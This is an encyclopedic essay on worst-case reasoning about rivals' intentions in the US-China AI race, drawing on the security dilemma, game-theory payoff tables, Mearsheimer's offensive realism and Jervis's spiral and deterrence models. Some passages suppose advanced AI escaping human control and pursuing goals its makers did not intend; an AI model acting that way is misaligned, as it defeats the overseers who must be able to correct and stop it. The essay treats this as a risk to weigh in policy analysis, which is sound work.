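# Worst-case assumptions about rivals' intentions and escalation in AI competition

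## The problem of a rival whose intentions cannot be seen

Making a worst-case assumption about a rival means acting as if it has the most hostile intentions possible, regardless of how likely they are. Governments have reasoned this way about fleets, armies and nuclear missiles. Whether to reason this way about artificial intelligence is now an open question, mostly for the United States and China but also for the companies that build the strongest systems. The answer matters because the assumption can seem to justify rushing a dangerous technology or attacking whoever else is building it.

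Suppose a government learns that a rival is building a powerful capability, such as a group of very large data centres for training AI. It can photograph the buildings from orbit and estimate how much electricity they draw, but it cannot see what the rival plans to do with the AI. The rival may be a security-seeker, which wants to be safe and would not attack or dominate anyone if it felt safe. Or it may be an aggressor, which wants to gain at others' expense even when nothing threatens it. Both would build the same data centres, so the government cannot tell from the data centres which one it faces.

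Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, divide the government's problem into a dilemma of interpretation (is this build-up for protection or for gain?) and then a dilemma of response (should it deter the rival or reassure it?). Misplaced suspicion can create hostility that neither side wanted, while misplaced trust can leave a state open to coercion. Their example is Britain in the mid-1930s, when ministers had to choose a policy without knowing what the new Nazi government intended. Confronting German rearmament might add to the nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had already stirred up, but accepting rearmament might let Germany get ahead in any arms race that followed.

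### No one to appeal to

A person who fears a neighbour can call the police, but a state that fears a rival has no higher authority to turn to. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* traces this point to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a common ruler, a "Leviathan", live in fear of one another however decent they are individually. Scholars of international relations call the lack of an authority above states "anarchy", a term that in this use does not mean chaos.

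States mostly keep the treaties they sign, but if one side cheats, the other has to enforce the treaty itself. The United Nations Security Council can order action against a country, but the United States and China can each veto it. The political scientist Robert Jervis stressed in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the lack of an outside enforcer hurts even states that are content with the status quo. He wrote that a policy of cooperation that would reward everyone if others joined in "may bring disaster if they do not". Companies are better placed, since rivals in the same country at least share a government and its courts.

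### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without a "higher unity" over them worry about being attacked, so they acquire power to protect themselves. Their power makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep acquiring power.

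Suppose two neighbours, A and B, each have ten army divisions and want only to be left alone. A becomes nervous and raises two more, purely for defence. B sees that A's twelve divisions could invade as well as defend, so it raises three. A knows that its own two were harmless, so it can think of no innocent reason for B's three and takes them as proof that it was right to worry. Both have now spent a great deal of money and are less safe than before. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safe make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

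The British historian Herbert Butterfield, who described the same predicament in 1951, was interested in A's mistake. Leaders feel their own fear vividly but find it very hard to imagine the other side's fear, or to believe that anyone could honestly be afraid of them. Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma". According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), he saw no prospect of leaders overcoming the mutual suspicion, while Herz thought that leaders who understood the dilemma could soften it. Much of the later argument is about which of them was right. Jervis's spiral model develops the idea that security-seekers mistake each other's defensive steps for hostility. Offensive realism, a theory associated with John Mearsheimer, is more pessimistic and expects great powers to seek as much power as they can get.

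A cannot simply explain itself, partly because weapons are ambiguous. Booth and Wheeler cite American missile defence under George W. Bush. Washington presented it as a shield against small attacks from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Critics elsewhere pointed out that a shield would also help an attacker, who could strike first with nuclear missiles and then use the defences to stop whatever the victim had left. Explanation also fails partly because no government can fully know what another is thinking, least of all when both keep secrets and sometimes lie.

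AI makes the ambiguity worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, an early application of the idea to the United States and China, Meserole (2018) pointed to uncertainty about how armies would use AI and how powerful it would become. Private firms also do most of the development, for commercial reasons, so a purely civilian programme can look like the first stage of a military one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count aircraft.

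The concept applies only when both sides want only security, as the two neighbours in the example do. If B planned to invade, A's fear would be correct and there would be no misunderstanding to clear up.

### Arms races and two games

In an arms race, rivals build up their capabilities in response to each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of an arms race, and the best choice differs between them.

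In both games, A and B choose at the same time whether to hold back or to race. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, even though each would get 3 if both held back. Better information about B's plans would not help. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still race, because A most prefers to be ahead.

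**Trust dilemma (stag hunt)**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. In this game, both rivals prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. A wants to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable outcomes. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

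To work out how confident A must be that B will hold back, we need to treat the numbers as amounts, not just rankings. If B holds back with probability *p*, holding back gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If holding back while B races is much worse for A, with a payoff of −7 instead of 1, A should hold back only if *p* is above nine tenths, even though it still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

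When B's intentions are hidden, A may not know which payoff table describes B. A rival that seeks security might have the payoffs of the trust dilemma, while a rival that most wants to be ahead has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs can also change. Jervis argued that even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes more likely when exploitation does the victim little harm and brings the exploiter little gain, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

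### What advanced AI adds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because each generation could speed up the development of the next. This process is called an intelligence explosion.

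This is where the fear of a decisive strategic advantage comes from, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a military version of the idea and set two conditions for it. The jump in capability must be very fast, since otherwise other states can keep pace or intervene. It must also defeat existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Both conditions are hard to meet. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues report, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

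But a government can worry about such an advantage without being sure it is possible. In most arms races, a state that has trusted a rival too much can notice the mistake and catch up, but it may not get a second chance if the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. The −7 in the sum above represents that outcome.

The risk of loss of control weakens this case for suspicion. Loss of control is an outcome in which advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and can no longer be stopped. An AI strong enough to overpower every rival army could also overpower the army of the country that built it, and a race leaves less time to prevent this. A state that races against a rival who would have held back may therefore cause a disaster for both, as well as wasting money as A and B did on their divisions.

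For this reason, and because a race could also bring war and an extreme concentration of power at home, Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. That seems right for a government that takes those dangers seriously. A government confident that it could control the AI, and that no one would go to war to stop it, may still prefer winning to any other outcome.

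Their worked example shows how much a government's decision can depend on its reading of a rival, even when it recognizes the danger of the technology. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States refrains, and it would regard the outcome as equally terrible, whether that was loss of control or Chinese dominance. Building therefore carries a 10% risk and refraining a 20% risk, so it builds. If its estimate for China were 5% instead, the same reasoning would lead it to refrain, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

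### Racing, sabotage and preventive strike

A worried government has many mild options, such as talks, better security for its own laboratories, or limits on chip exports. Its drastic options are racing, sabotage and preventive strikes.

Racing means trying to get the capability first by moving faster than the government would otherwise choose. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Sabotage means damaging the rival's project by means short of open attack, for instance with a cyberattack that ruins months of training. A saboteur can hope to stay hidden, or at least to deny responsibility. A preventive strike is an open attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and the likely targets would be data centres and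 chip factories. A frightened security-seeker might do any of these things, and to its rival it would look very much like an aggressor.

People often confuse preventive attack with pre-emptive attack, which answers an attack thought to be imminent. Katzke and Futerman write "preemptive" for strikes on an unfinished AI project, which are usually called preventive. The two kinds of attack rest on different evidence. A government that bombs missiles while the enemy is fuelling them is acting on something it can observe and a guess about the next few hours, whereas one that bombs a half-built data centre is acting on a forecast of how strong the rival will become and what it will then want. A strike on a rival three weeks from superintelligence is still preventive, because the rival is about to become much stronger but may have no plan to attack anyone.

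### The competitors in late 2026

In early December 2026 the United States is ahead in AI and China is close behind. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies make competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Estimates of the gap vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best publicly available proprietary ones. On December 3 the leading downloadable model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The comparison covers only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have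 reached the same scores earlier in private. In *China closes the technology gap with the US* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks calls the gap "narrow and fragile". *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) expects that it could widen to as much as nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

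## Writing down the worst-case assumption and what it recommends

The leading American and Chinese models are only months apart, so neither government can wait until the other's intentions are clear before deciding how fast to develop AI. The best-known argument for assuming the worst in that position is offensive realism. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, developed it to explain why great powers struggle for power even when all of them would be content with what they have.

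### From five assumptions to a search for power

Mearsheimer listed his assumptions in an interview that Booth, Wheeler and Williams (2006) published as *Conversations in International Relations*:

1. The international system is anarchic.
2. All great powers have some ability to attack others.
3. States can never be certain about other states' intentions.
4. States seek to survive.
5. Great powers are rational and think strategically.

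Mearsheimer derives a struggle for power from these five assumptions without assuming that any state is aggressive. Even if every great power is satisfied, each knows that the others could attack it and cannot rule out that one of them will. If an attack comes, no higher authority will help, which Mearsheimer calls the "911 problem", after the American emergency number. A state that wants above all to survive will therefore be afraid. Being rational, it will look for the best protection, which Mearsheimer thinks is to be so powerful that nobody dares attack. But power is relative, so one state's gain leaves the others weaker, and they have the same fears and draw the same conclusion. They all end up behaving like aggressors, which is the tragedy in the title of his main book, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001).

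Mearsheimer thinks a great power tries to dominate its own region and to stop any rival from dominating another. Dominating the whole world is almost impossible, but Snyder (2002) notes one exception in *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of his book. A state could do it with a nuclear superiority so complete that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would be similar. If superintelligence offered one, a follower of Mearsheimer would expect any great power with a realistic chance of getting it to try, even if it had no quarrel with the others.

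The argument depends most on the third assumption. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the previous generation, claimed to need only two assumptions, that the international system is anarchic and that states want to survive. In the second part of *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer objects that states which wanted only to survive, and knew this about each other, would have nothing to fear. He borrows a comparison from the political scientist Randall Schweller, who said that people in a world that had never known crime would have no concept of security. For states to fear each other, there has to be some chance that an aggressor exists or will exist one day.

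### Intentions now and intentions later

"Uncertain intentions" can refer to a rival's present intentions or its future ones. A rival government's present plans for AI exist in orders, minutes and people's heads, so a spy, a defector or a revealing decision could in principle disclose them. Its future intentions have not been formed yet, and as Mearsheimer points out in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), it is almost impossible to know who will lead a country in five or more years, let alone what they will think about foreign policy. His forecast about China concerns future intentions. He sets aside how China will behave in the near term and argues that, once it is about as strong as the United States, it will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere.

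Good evidence about present intentions therefore answers only part of Mearsheimer's worry. But if any remaining doubt required assuming the worst, no evidence could ever matter, and the rule would apply to friends as much as to rivals. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) gives the example of Canadians, who cannot be certain that the United States will never invade but know well enough that it will not do so soon, despite the enormous imbalance of power.

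AI strengthens the worry about the future because a decisive strategic advantage would pass from the leaders who won it to successors nobody can yet identify. Rivals would therefore have something to fear even if today's leaders were entirely trustworthy. Beijing and Washington both have this reason to fear each other.

### Possibility and probability

Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, identified the assumption that takes a state from being unsure what a rival wants to acting as if the rival wants the worst. The assumption is that states respond to the *possibility* of attack rather than its *probability*, and he argued that realists disagree about it. On the possibility view, which he finds in both Waltz and Mearsheimer, a rational state always stays on guard and tries to match the forces of potential attackers, however unlikely they are to attack. On the probability view, which he calls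 postclassical realism, a state estimates the danger and may accept slightly more of it for a large gain elsewhere.

The two views lead to different budgets. A state that responds to mere possibility puts military readiness ahead of economic growth whenever the two conflict, and the short term ahead of the long term. Brooks gives North Korea as an example. Britain in the mid-1930s did the opposite, giving up some short-term safety from military rivals to protect its economy. Its example shows that a government can weigh probabilities and still misjudge them.

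Brooks finds that realists give three reasons for the possibility view: war can destroy a state, intentions cannot be known for certain and may change overnight, and a state's own defences are the only real assurance it has. He replies that even if all three are true, a rational state might still economise on defence when attack is unlikely, because defence is expensive. The worst-case view is therefore an additional assumption about how fearful people are, not a consequence of anarchy, and Brooks thinks it explains more in Waltz's theory than anarchy does. He leaves open whether it describes real governments well.

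Shiping Tang, another political scientist, reached a similar result in 2008 by asking how states should cope with fear. He found that offensive realists think states should always assume the worst, which in effect removes the uncertainty by treating hostility as a fact. Everyone else thinks states should not always do so and can reduce both the uncertainty and the fear. Neither position follows from the five assumptions, so Tang, as Slenzok reports, counts Mearsheimer's worst-case rule as a sixth. Slenzok adds that even if intentions were completely unknowable, states would have no more reason to guess that they are hostile than to guess anything else.

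### The rule in numbers

A small example makes the disagreement precise. A government must choose between restraint and racing without knowing which kind of rival it faces. A security-seeker will match the government's choice, whereas an aggressor will race regardless. The figures are invented and measure how good or bad each result is for the government.

| | Rival is a security-seeker | Rival is an aggressor |
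|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | −100 |
| Race | 4 | −40 |

Racing against an aggressor is still bad, because the race is costly and the government may lose, but it is better than letting the aggressor win unopposed.

Maximin, which expresses Brooks's possibility view as a decision rule, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of restraint is −100 and the worst outcome of racing is −40, so a government using maximin races. The left-hand column doesn't affect its choice. It would still race if peace were worth 10,000 instead of 10, or if the chance of facing an aggressor were one in a million.

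The probability view corresponds to expected value, which weights each result by its chance. If the chance of an aggressor is *p*, then:

- restraint is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
- racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 4 − 44*p*

Racing is better when 66*p* is greater than 6, or when *p* is above 1 in 11 (about 9%). A government that puts *p* at 5% should hold back, and one that puts it at 20% should race.

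Racing gives up 6 points if the rival is a security-seeker and saves 60 if it is an aggressor, so the threshold is 6/(6 + 60), or 1/11. It depends more on how much racing helps against an aggressor than on how terrible the aggressor is. If racing barely helped, so that the −40 became −99, maximin would still favour racing to save a single point, but expected value would favour it only if the chance of an aggressor were above 6 in 7.

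Expected-value reasoning can also favour racing even when aggression is very unlikely. If restraint against an aggressor led to a loss of a million instead of 100, and racing still limited the loss to 40, a chance of about six in a million that the rival was an aggressor would justify racing. Snyder complains that discussions of the security dilemma often leave out the harm that can come from doing nothing, although a rival who exploits inaction may do far more harm than an unnecessary defence would have done. Someone who believes this about AI doesn't need maximin to make the case for racing. They can argue openly that the loss in the top right-hand cell is large and that there is a realistic chance of ending up there.

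When two security-seekers both use maximin, each races and gets 4, though 10 was available to each. Neither discovers the mistake, because each sees the other racing, as it assumed an aggressor would. Neither can fix this alone, because restraint no longer earns 10 once a harmless rival has decided to race whatever happens. Maximin therefore harms even a government that does not use it.

### Adding loss of control

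So far the worst possibility considered has been a hostile rival. Suppose that AI built in a race may also escape human control, and that this outcome is valued at −1000. There are now four situations to consider, and what the worst-case assumption recommends depends largely on whether the government would be exposed to this danger if only its rival raced.

| | Security-seeker, control holds | Security-seeker, control fails | Aggressor, control holds | Aggressor, control fails |
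|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | −1000 | −40 | −1000 |
| Restrain, if only one's own racing is dangerous | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Restrain, if the rival's racing is dangerous too | 10 | 10 | −100 | −1000 |

The middle row might describe a leader whose rival is too far behind to build anything uncontrollable. The worst outcome is −1000 for racing and −100 for restraint, so maximin now favours restraint. Nothing about the rival has changed, and the government assumes the worst as firmly as before.

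If the rival's AI could also escape control, restraint doesn't guarantee protection, because an aggressor will race anyway. Racing and restraint then have the same worst outcome, −1000, so maximin doesn't favor either. The government in Katzke and Futerman's example would face the same tie, because it dreads loss of control and Chinese dominance equally. It decides only by comparing their probabilities.

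Comparing the next-worst results does not reliably break the tie, because the answer depends on how the government lists the outcomes. In the table, the next-worst result is another −1000 for racing and −100 for restraint, which favors restraint. But if the government lists each distinct outcome only once, the next-worst results are −40 for racing and −100 for restraint, which favors racing. A choice between two ways of risking human extinction should not depend on how outcomes are listed. Comparing expected values avoids the problem because the comparison depends on how much each option changes the chance of the disaster, and a disaster that is equally likely either way cancels out.

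The policy that maximin supports therefore depends on which disasters are on the list. An official who lists Chinese domination will want to race, and a safety researcher who lists loss of control will want to stop. Both can truthfully say they are assuming the worst. When someone defends a policy this way, useful questions are which other disasters they considered and whether the policy makes any of them more likely.

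### Whether the conclusion follows

Even without AI, critics doubt that Mearsheimer's conclusion follows from his five assumptions. Snyder observes that Waltz would find little fault with the assumptions, yet Waltz concludes that states should seek only an "appropriate" amount of power. Snyder traces the difference to an unstated assumption that Mearsheimer's states value security much more than Waltz's do. He suggests treating security as the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some reasonable period. A state can raise that probability by adding armies or territory until the extra safety is no longer worth the resources it takes. Waltz thinks states reach that point well before domination, while Mearsheimer's states keep adding to their power.

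Norbert Slenzok, a political scientist at the University of Zielona Góra in Poland, goes further. He argues that Mearsheimer's argument requires survival to be an *absolute* goal, one that no amount of anything else can outweigh. People need their health for nearly everything they want to do, but they still trade some of it for other things. States also have schools and pensions to pay for, and each addition to security is worth less than the one before. Slenzok accepts that somebody could consistently rank security above everything else, but he denies that it is sensible to build a theory on the assumption that most leaders do.

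In the arithmetic above, the threshold for racing falls towards zero as the harm that racing prevents grows without limit, so maximising expected value leads to the same choice as maximin. A government that puts survival above everything else should therefore respond to the mere possibility of attack. Slenzok's point about diminishing returns also applies less to AI than to armies, because the fear is of one irreversible defeat rather than of having slightly too few tanks. But a government that treats survival as absolute has to treat every threat to it that way, including an AI that nobody can control, so the absolute goal no longer clearly favours racing.

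A state that wants to dominate may still be unwise to try. Slenzok notes that of the five bids for regional hegemony that Mearsheimer discusses, four failed (Napoleonic France, Germany twice, and Japan). Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were unusually weak. Seeking safety by dominating others seems to have put states at great risk of destruction. According to Snyder, Mearsheimer replies that the losers took calculated risks and came close to winning, and that coalitions against a rising power are hard to assemble. That may excuse their attempts, but it hardly shows that taking such risks is the safest course for a state whose main goal is to survive.

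Mearsheimer's own account of rationality also fits badly with ignoring probabilities. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) writes that rational states try to gauge what other states want, and that they compare strategies by their chances of success as well as their costs and benefits. Slenzok argues that if other states' preferences are unknowable, nobody can plan strategically, and if they are knowable, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful. This omits the case where a government knows enough to plan but not enough to be sure. Such a government has partial evidence, and the usual way to handle that is with probabilities.

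The interviewers in *Conversations in International Relations* asked Mearsheimer whether uncertainty about the future had justified a preventive war against Iraq, since nobody could be sure where its nuclear weapons might end up in ten or fifteen years. Mearsheimer said no. He had preferred containment, even if it meant living with a nuclear-armed Iraq, because his cost-benefit analysis favoured it. He thought it "highly unlikely" that Iraq would give such weapons to terrorists, since its leaders would fear American retaliation.

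This could be consistent with his theory if he assumed the worst about what Saddam Hussein wanted and then reasoned normally about what Saddam would dare to do. That rule is much more moderate than maximin. A government applying it to AI would assume that its rival wants to dominate, then ask whether the rival could, at what risk, and what would deter it. After answering those questions, the government might decide not to race.

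### The charge that the assumption defeats itself

Booth, Wheeler and Williams also objected to Mearsheimer that assuming the worst can be self-defeating, as the two security-seekers illustrate. They proposed a careful course between worst-case and best-case thinking, and gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as an example. Gorbachev came to see that his forces looked threatening to the West, cut back the ones most useful for a surprise attack, and over time made it very hard for Western governments to believe he was only pretending.

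Mearsheimer agreed that states sometimes miss chances for peace, but said they have no choice if they hope to survive. He thought that Western fear faded under Gorbachev because Soviet power collapsed, and that signals of good intentions had little to do with it. His main reply was that his critics never specify how a state can assure others that it has no aggressive goals now, and especially that it will have none later. Building only defensive weapons would work in theory, but in practice defensive weapons are hard to tell from offensive ones. He said that if someone could show that states can communicate their intentions to each other, it would be a "mortal blow" to his theory.

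The demand for a specific method is fair, and harder to meet for AI than for tanks. But Mearsheimer asks for more than the objection requires. In the example above, a government that puts the chance of an aggressor at 20% should race. If some act of restraint by the rival lowers that estimate to 5%, the government should hold back, even though it still can't be sure of the rival's intentions. Reassurance has to bring the estimate below a threshold, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Against a rival who might win permanent control of the world, the threshold could be so low that no available signal would be enough.

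### Planning for a bad case without acting on it

People also use "assume the worst" to mean something milder. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay on the *Foreign Affairs* website, Chorev and Predd (2025) are concerned with a crisis brought on by the technology and do not ask anyone to presume that China is hostile. They recall how the attacks of September 11, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take. Artificial general intelligence could be even more disruptive. Since nobody knows how it will develop, Chorev and Predd want leaders to debate competing strategies cautiously, prepare for hard trade-offs, and look for practical steps that reduce risk and strengthen American competitiveness.

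In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman similarly warn that confident policies rest on hidden assumptions about where AI is going, and that the United States could lose its lead by planning for only one future. They describe eight possible worlds and want a strategy that protects the American advantage in all of them. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a particular danger appears.

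A government can prepare for the worst case while thinking it unlikely, just as a household buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. It can write a plan for a sudden Chinese breakthrough, decide who would be in charge, and protect its laboratories against theft without speeding up its own AI programme.

The difference is clearer if the government has a third option, to hold back but prepare. Preparing lowers the result against a security-seeker from 10 to 9. Against an aggressor, the government starts late but has a plan, so the result is −50 instead of −100. Maximin still favours racing, because its worst result is −40. Expected value favours preparing whenever the chance of an aggressor is between about 2% (1 in 51) and 33%. At 20%, racing beat simple restraint, but preparing beats both, so much of the apparent case for racing came from leaving out this option.

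Preparation has two weaknesses. First, a rival may be unable to tell it from racing, and may race in response. Better locks on a laboratory threaten nobody, but in satellite images a stockpile of chips for an emergency programme looks much like a programme already under way. Second, preparation works only if there is time to use it. With a year's warning, a government could safely wait and see. But if a rival could go from a visible breakthrough to an unbeatable lead in a few weeks, a government with an excellent plan might finish no better than one without, and the −50 would fall back towards −100.

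## Telling an aggressor from a frightened rival

A government that gives up maximin has to estimate how likely its rival is to be an aggressor. The third chapter of Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the usual starting point, compares two explanations of how wars begin. A government that acts on the wrong one can bring about the war it was trying to prevent.

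### Two explanations of war

In the deterrence model, war starts because an aggressor doubts that others will resist. A state makes a concession, hoping to satisfy its rival, but the rival decides that its threats worked and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival takes this for another bluff and goes too far. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes on Jervis's chapter, identifies a mistake on each side. The state expects concessions to improve the rival's behaviour, and the rival expects the state's later threats to be empty.

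In the spiral model, neither side wants a war. One state threatens or punishes the other, expecting it to back off, but the other becomes frightened or angry and builds up its arms. The first state concludes that it was too mild and increases the pressure. Two states with only minor differences can end up fighting over them.

Threats are safer than concessions against an aggressor, which would conclude from concessions that nobody will fight, but they are dangerous against a frightened rival because they confirm its fears. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls deterrence the standard prescription against a "greedy" state and considers an insecure state the harder case because of the security dilemma.

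In a later article, *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) observed that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what a particular state intends, not about theory. Each model can be true of different rivals.

### Hitler, the Kaiser and Fashoda

Hitler is the standard example of the deterrence model. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of its own. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) treats Hitler's signature as a deception and quotes his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasting in 1940 that Germany's enemies had let it slip through the "risky zone" while it armed.

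Jervis nevertheless doubts that firmness would have kept the peace. Hitler preferred war to giving up his aims, and Britain and France preferred war to letting him achieve them. If they had understood him, they would have fought earlier, when they could have won more easily. The appeasers misread Hitler, but their opponents were also wrong to think that threats would stop him. *Deterrence and Perception*, a separate article by Jervis, adds that by September 1939 Hitler did expect Britain and France to fight. He doubted that they would carry on once Poland had fallen, so the threat that might have deterred him was to continue the war, not merely to declare it.

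The usual example of a spiral is the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote in 1907 that Britain should resist German expansion whether or not Germany planned to dominate Europe. Thomas Sanderson, the recently retired head of the Foreign Office, replied that to foreigners the British Empire must itself look like a giant sprawled across the globe. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, proposed that both countries stop building battleships for a year, but Germany wasn't interested.

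More than seventy years later, Jervis still could not say whether the British had judged Germany correctly. He suspected the answer might not have mattered much, because Germany was strong, restless and paranoid, and Britain could not safely let it win another European war, whatever Germany's goals were.

The Fashoda crisis of 1898 fits neither model well. A small French expedition occupied Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and soon faced a much larger British force. Britain refused to bargain and readied its fleet. If France had been a frightened rival, as in the spiral model, British threats should have made it more hostile. Instead it withdrew, and six years later the two countries settled their colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale. France was not bent on conquering its neighbours, but it had little at stake on the Nile and a more dangerous rival in Germany. Threats can work against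 a state that is not an aggressor if it can give up what is demanded without much loss.

Rising tension is also weak evidence for the spiral model. The United States and Japan answered each other's moves throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. According to Jervis, this exchange mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its domination of China, and the United States was willing to fight to end that domination, so clearing up misunderstandings would not have helped.

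### How governments misread a frightened rival

Jervis thinks governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Butterfield identified one reason, which is that leaders with peaceful aims assume everyone can see that their aims are peaceful. In 1950, as American troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed they had given it no cause for alarm, so they attributed the attack to China's unremitting hostility.

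The same assumption makes arming look risk-free. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its forces when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because it would need the weapons if the Russians were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. This leaves out how peaceful Russians might respond to the weapons. In terms of the earlier payoff tables, it amounts to assuming that a security-seeker stays one whatever the government does.

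A government this sure that it looks harmless takes a rival's new weapons as proof of hostility, as A did in the example of the two neighbours, and may suspect even friendly steps. President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw a threatening motive in Nikita Khrushchev's arms cuts of the mid-1950s. Friendly steps are also easier to miss than hostile ones. An invasion or a new missile makes news, but American leaders drew few conclusions from Moscow's agreement in 1955 to a treaty restoring Austria's independence. A government watching a rival's AI programme will probably notice a new data centre more readily than a decision not to build one.

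The third error is to overlook how one's own conduct looks to others. People tend to think that circumstances forced them to act aggressively, and that the other side knows this. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, patriotic schoolbooks leave out the injuries a country has done to others, so the grievances of those it injured sound like malice. Even a country that understands why a rival fears someone else may not recognise that the rival fears it too. India saw why China felt threatened in 1950, yet regarded China's 1962 attack as unprovoked.

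Jervis suggested that every government should have an office for reconstructing how its rivals see the world, and that every policy paper should discuss how they would view the options. These measures would help with mistakes, but Van Evera notes in *Three Types of Spirals* that some spirals occur without any. A state may know that its weapons will alarm a rival and build them anyway because it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this kind of spiral a tragedy and the others blunders. One common blunder, which he attributes to Kaiser Wilhelm II, is to believe that threatened states usually give in, when they more often resist.

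Trying too hard to avoid these errors is also dangerous. In the 1930s many in Britain attributed German hostility largely to a fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war Israel believed that Egypt feared an attack. In both cases the sympathy was misplaced, though Jervis considers such sympathy rare. He thinks exaggerated suspicion is the more common mistake, but that view rests on a skewed sample because, as he concedes, scholars study conflicts much more than peaceful relationships.

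### Signs that help, and where they fail

The MIT notes suggest four things to ask about a rival before choosing between threats and concessions:

- Does it have large aims beyond the ones it declares, and does it know that it does? An aggressor usually knows what it is and assumes that others know too, so it reads concessions as weakness.
- Are its demands legitimate, and does it think they are? Giving in to an illegitimate demand sets a wider precedent.
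- How strong is it? A strong state is more likely to think that its threats, rather than the justice of its case, won the concession.
- Would the thing it wants help it to take more? If so, its aims may grow with its means.

The first question is what the government was originally trying to find out. The notes also describe an exception, the "neurotic Wilhelmine" state, which forgets each act of aggression as soon as it commits it. Such a state sincerely feels wronged, so conciliating it may be safer even though it is an aggressor.

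The legitimacy of a rival's demands is evidence of its intentions, but an aggressor can make its legitimate demands first. Germany had a fair case against parts of the Versailles settlement, and Hitler could describe the annexation of Austria and the Sudetenland as uniting Germans. He could not justify the occupation of Prague in March 1939 that way, but by then he was much stronger.

The questions about strength and further gains are easier to answer, but the answers help a government judge how much harm a mistake would do, not whether its rival is aggressive or frightened. Advanced chips would help China develop AI faster whether it wanted safety or domination. A government might reasonably refuse to sell them for that reason alone, but it would learn nothing about China's intentions by refusing.

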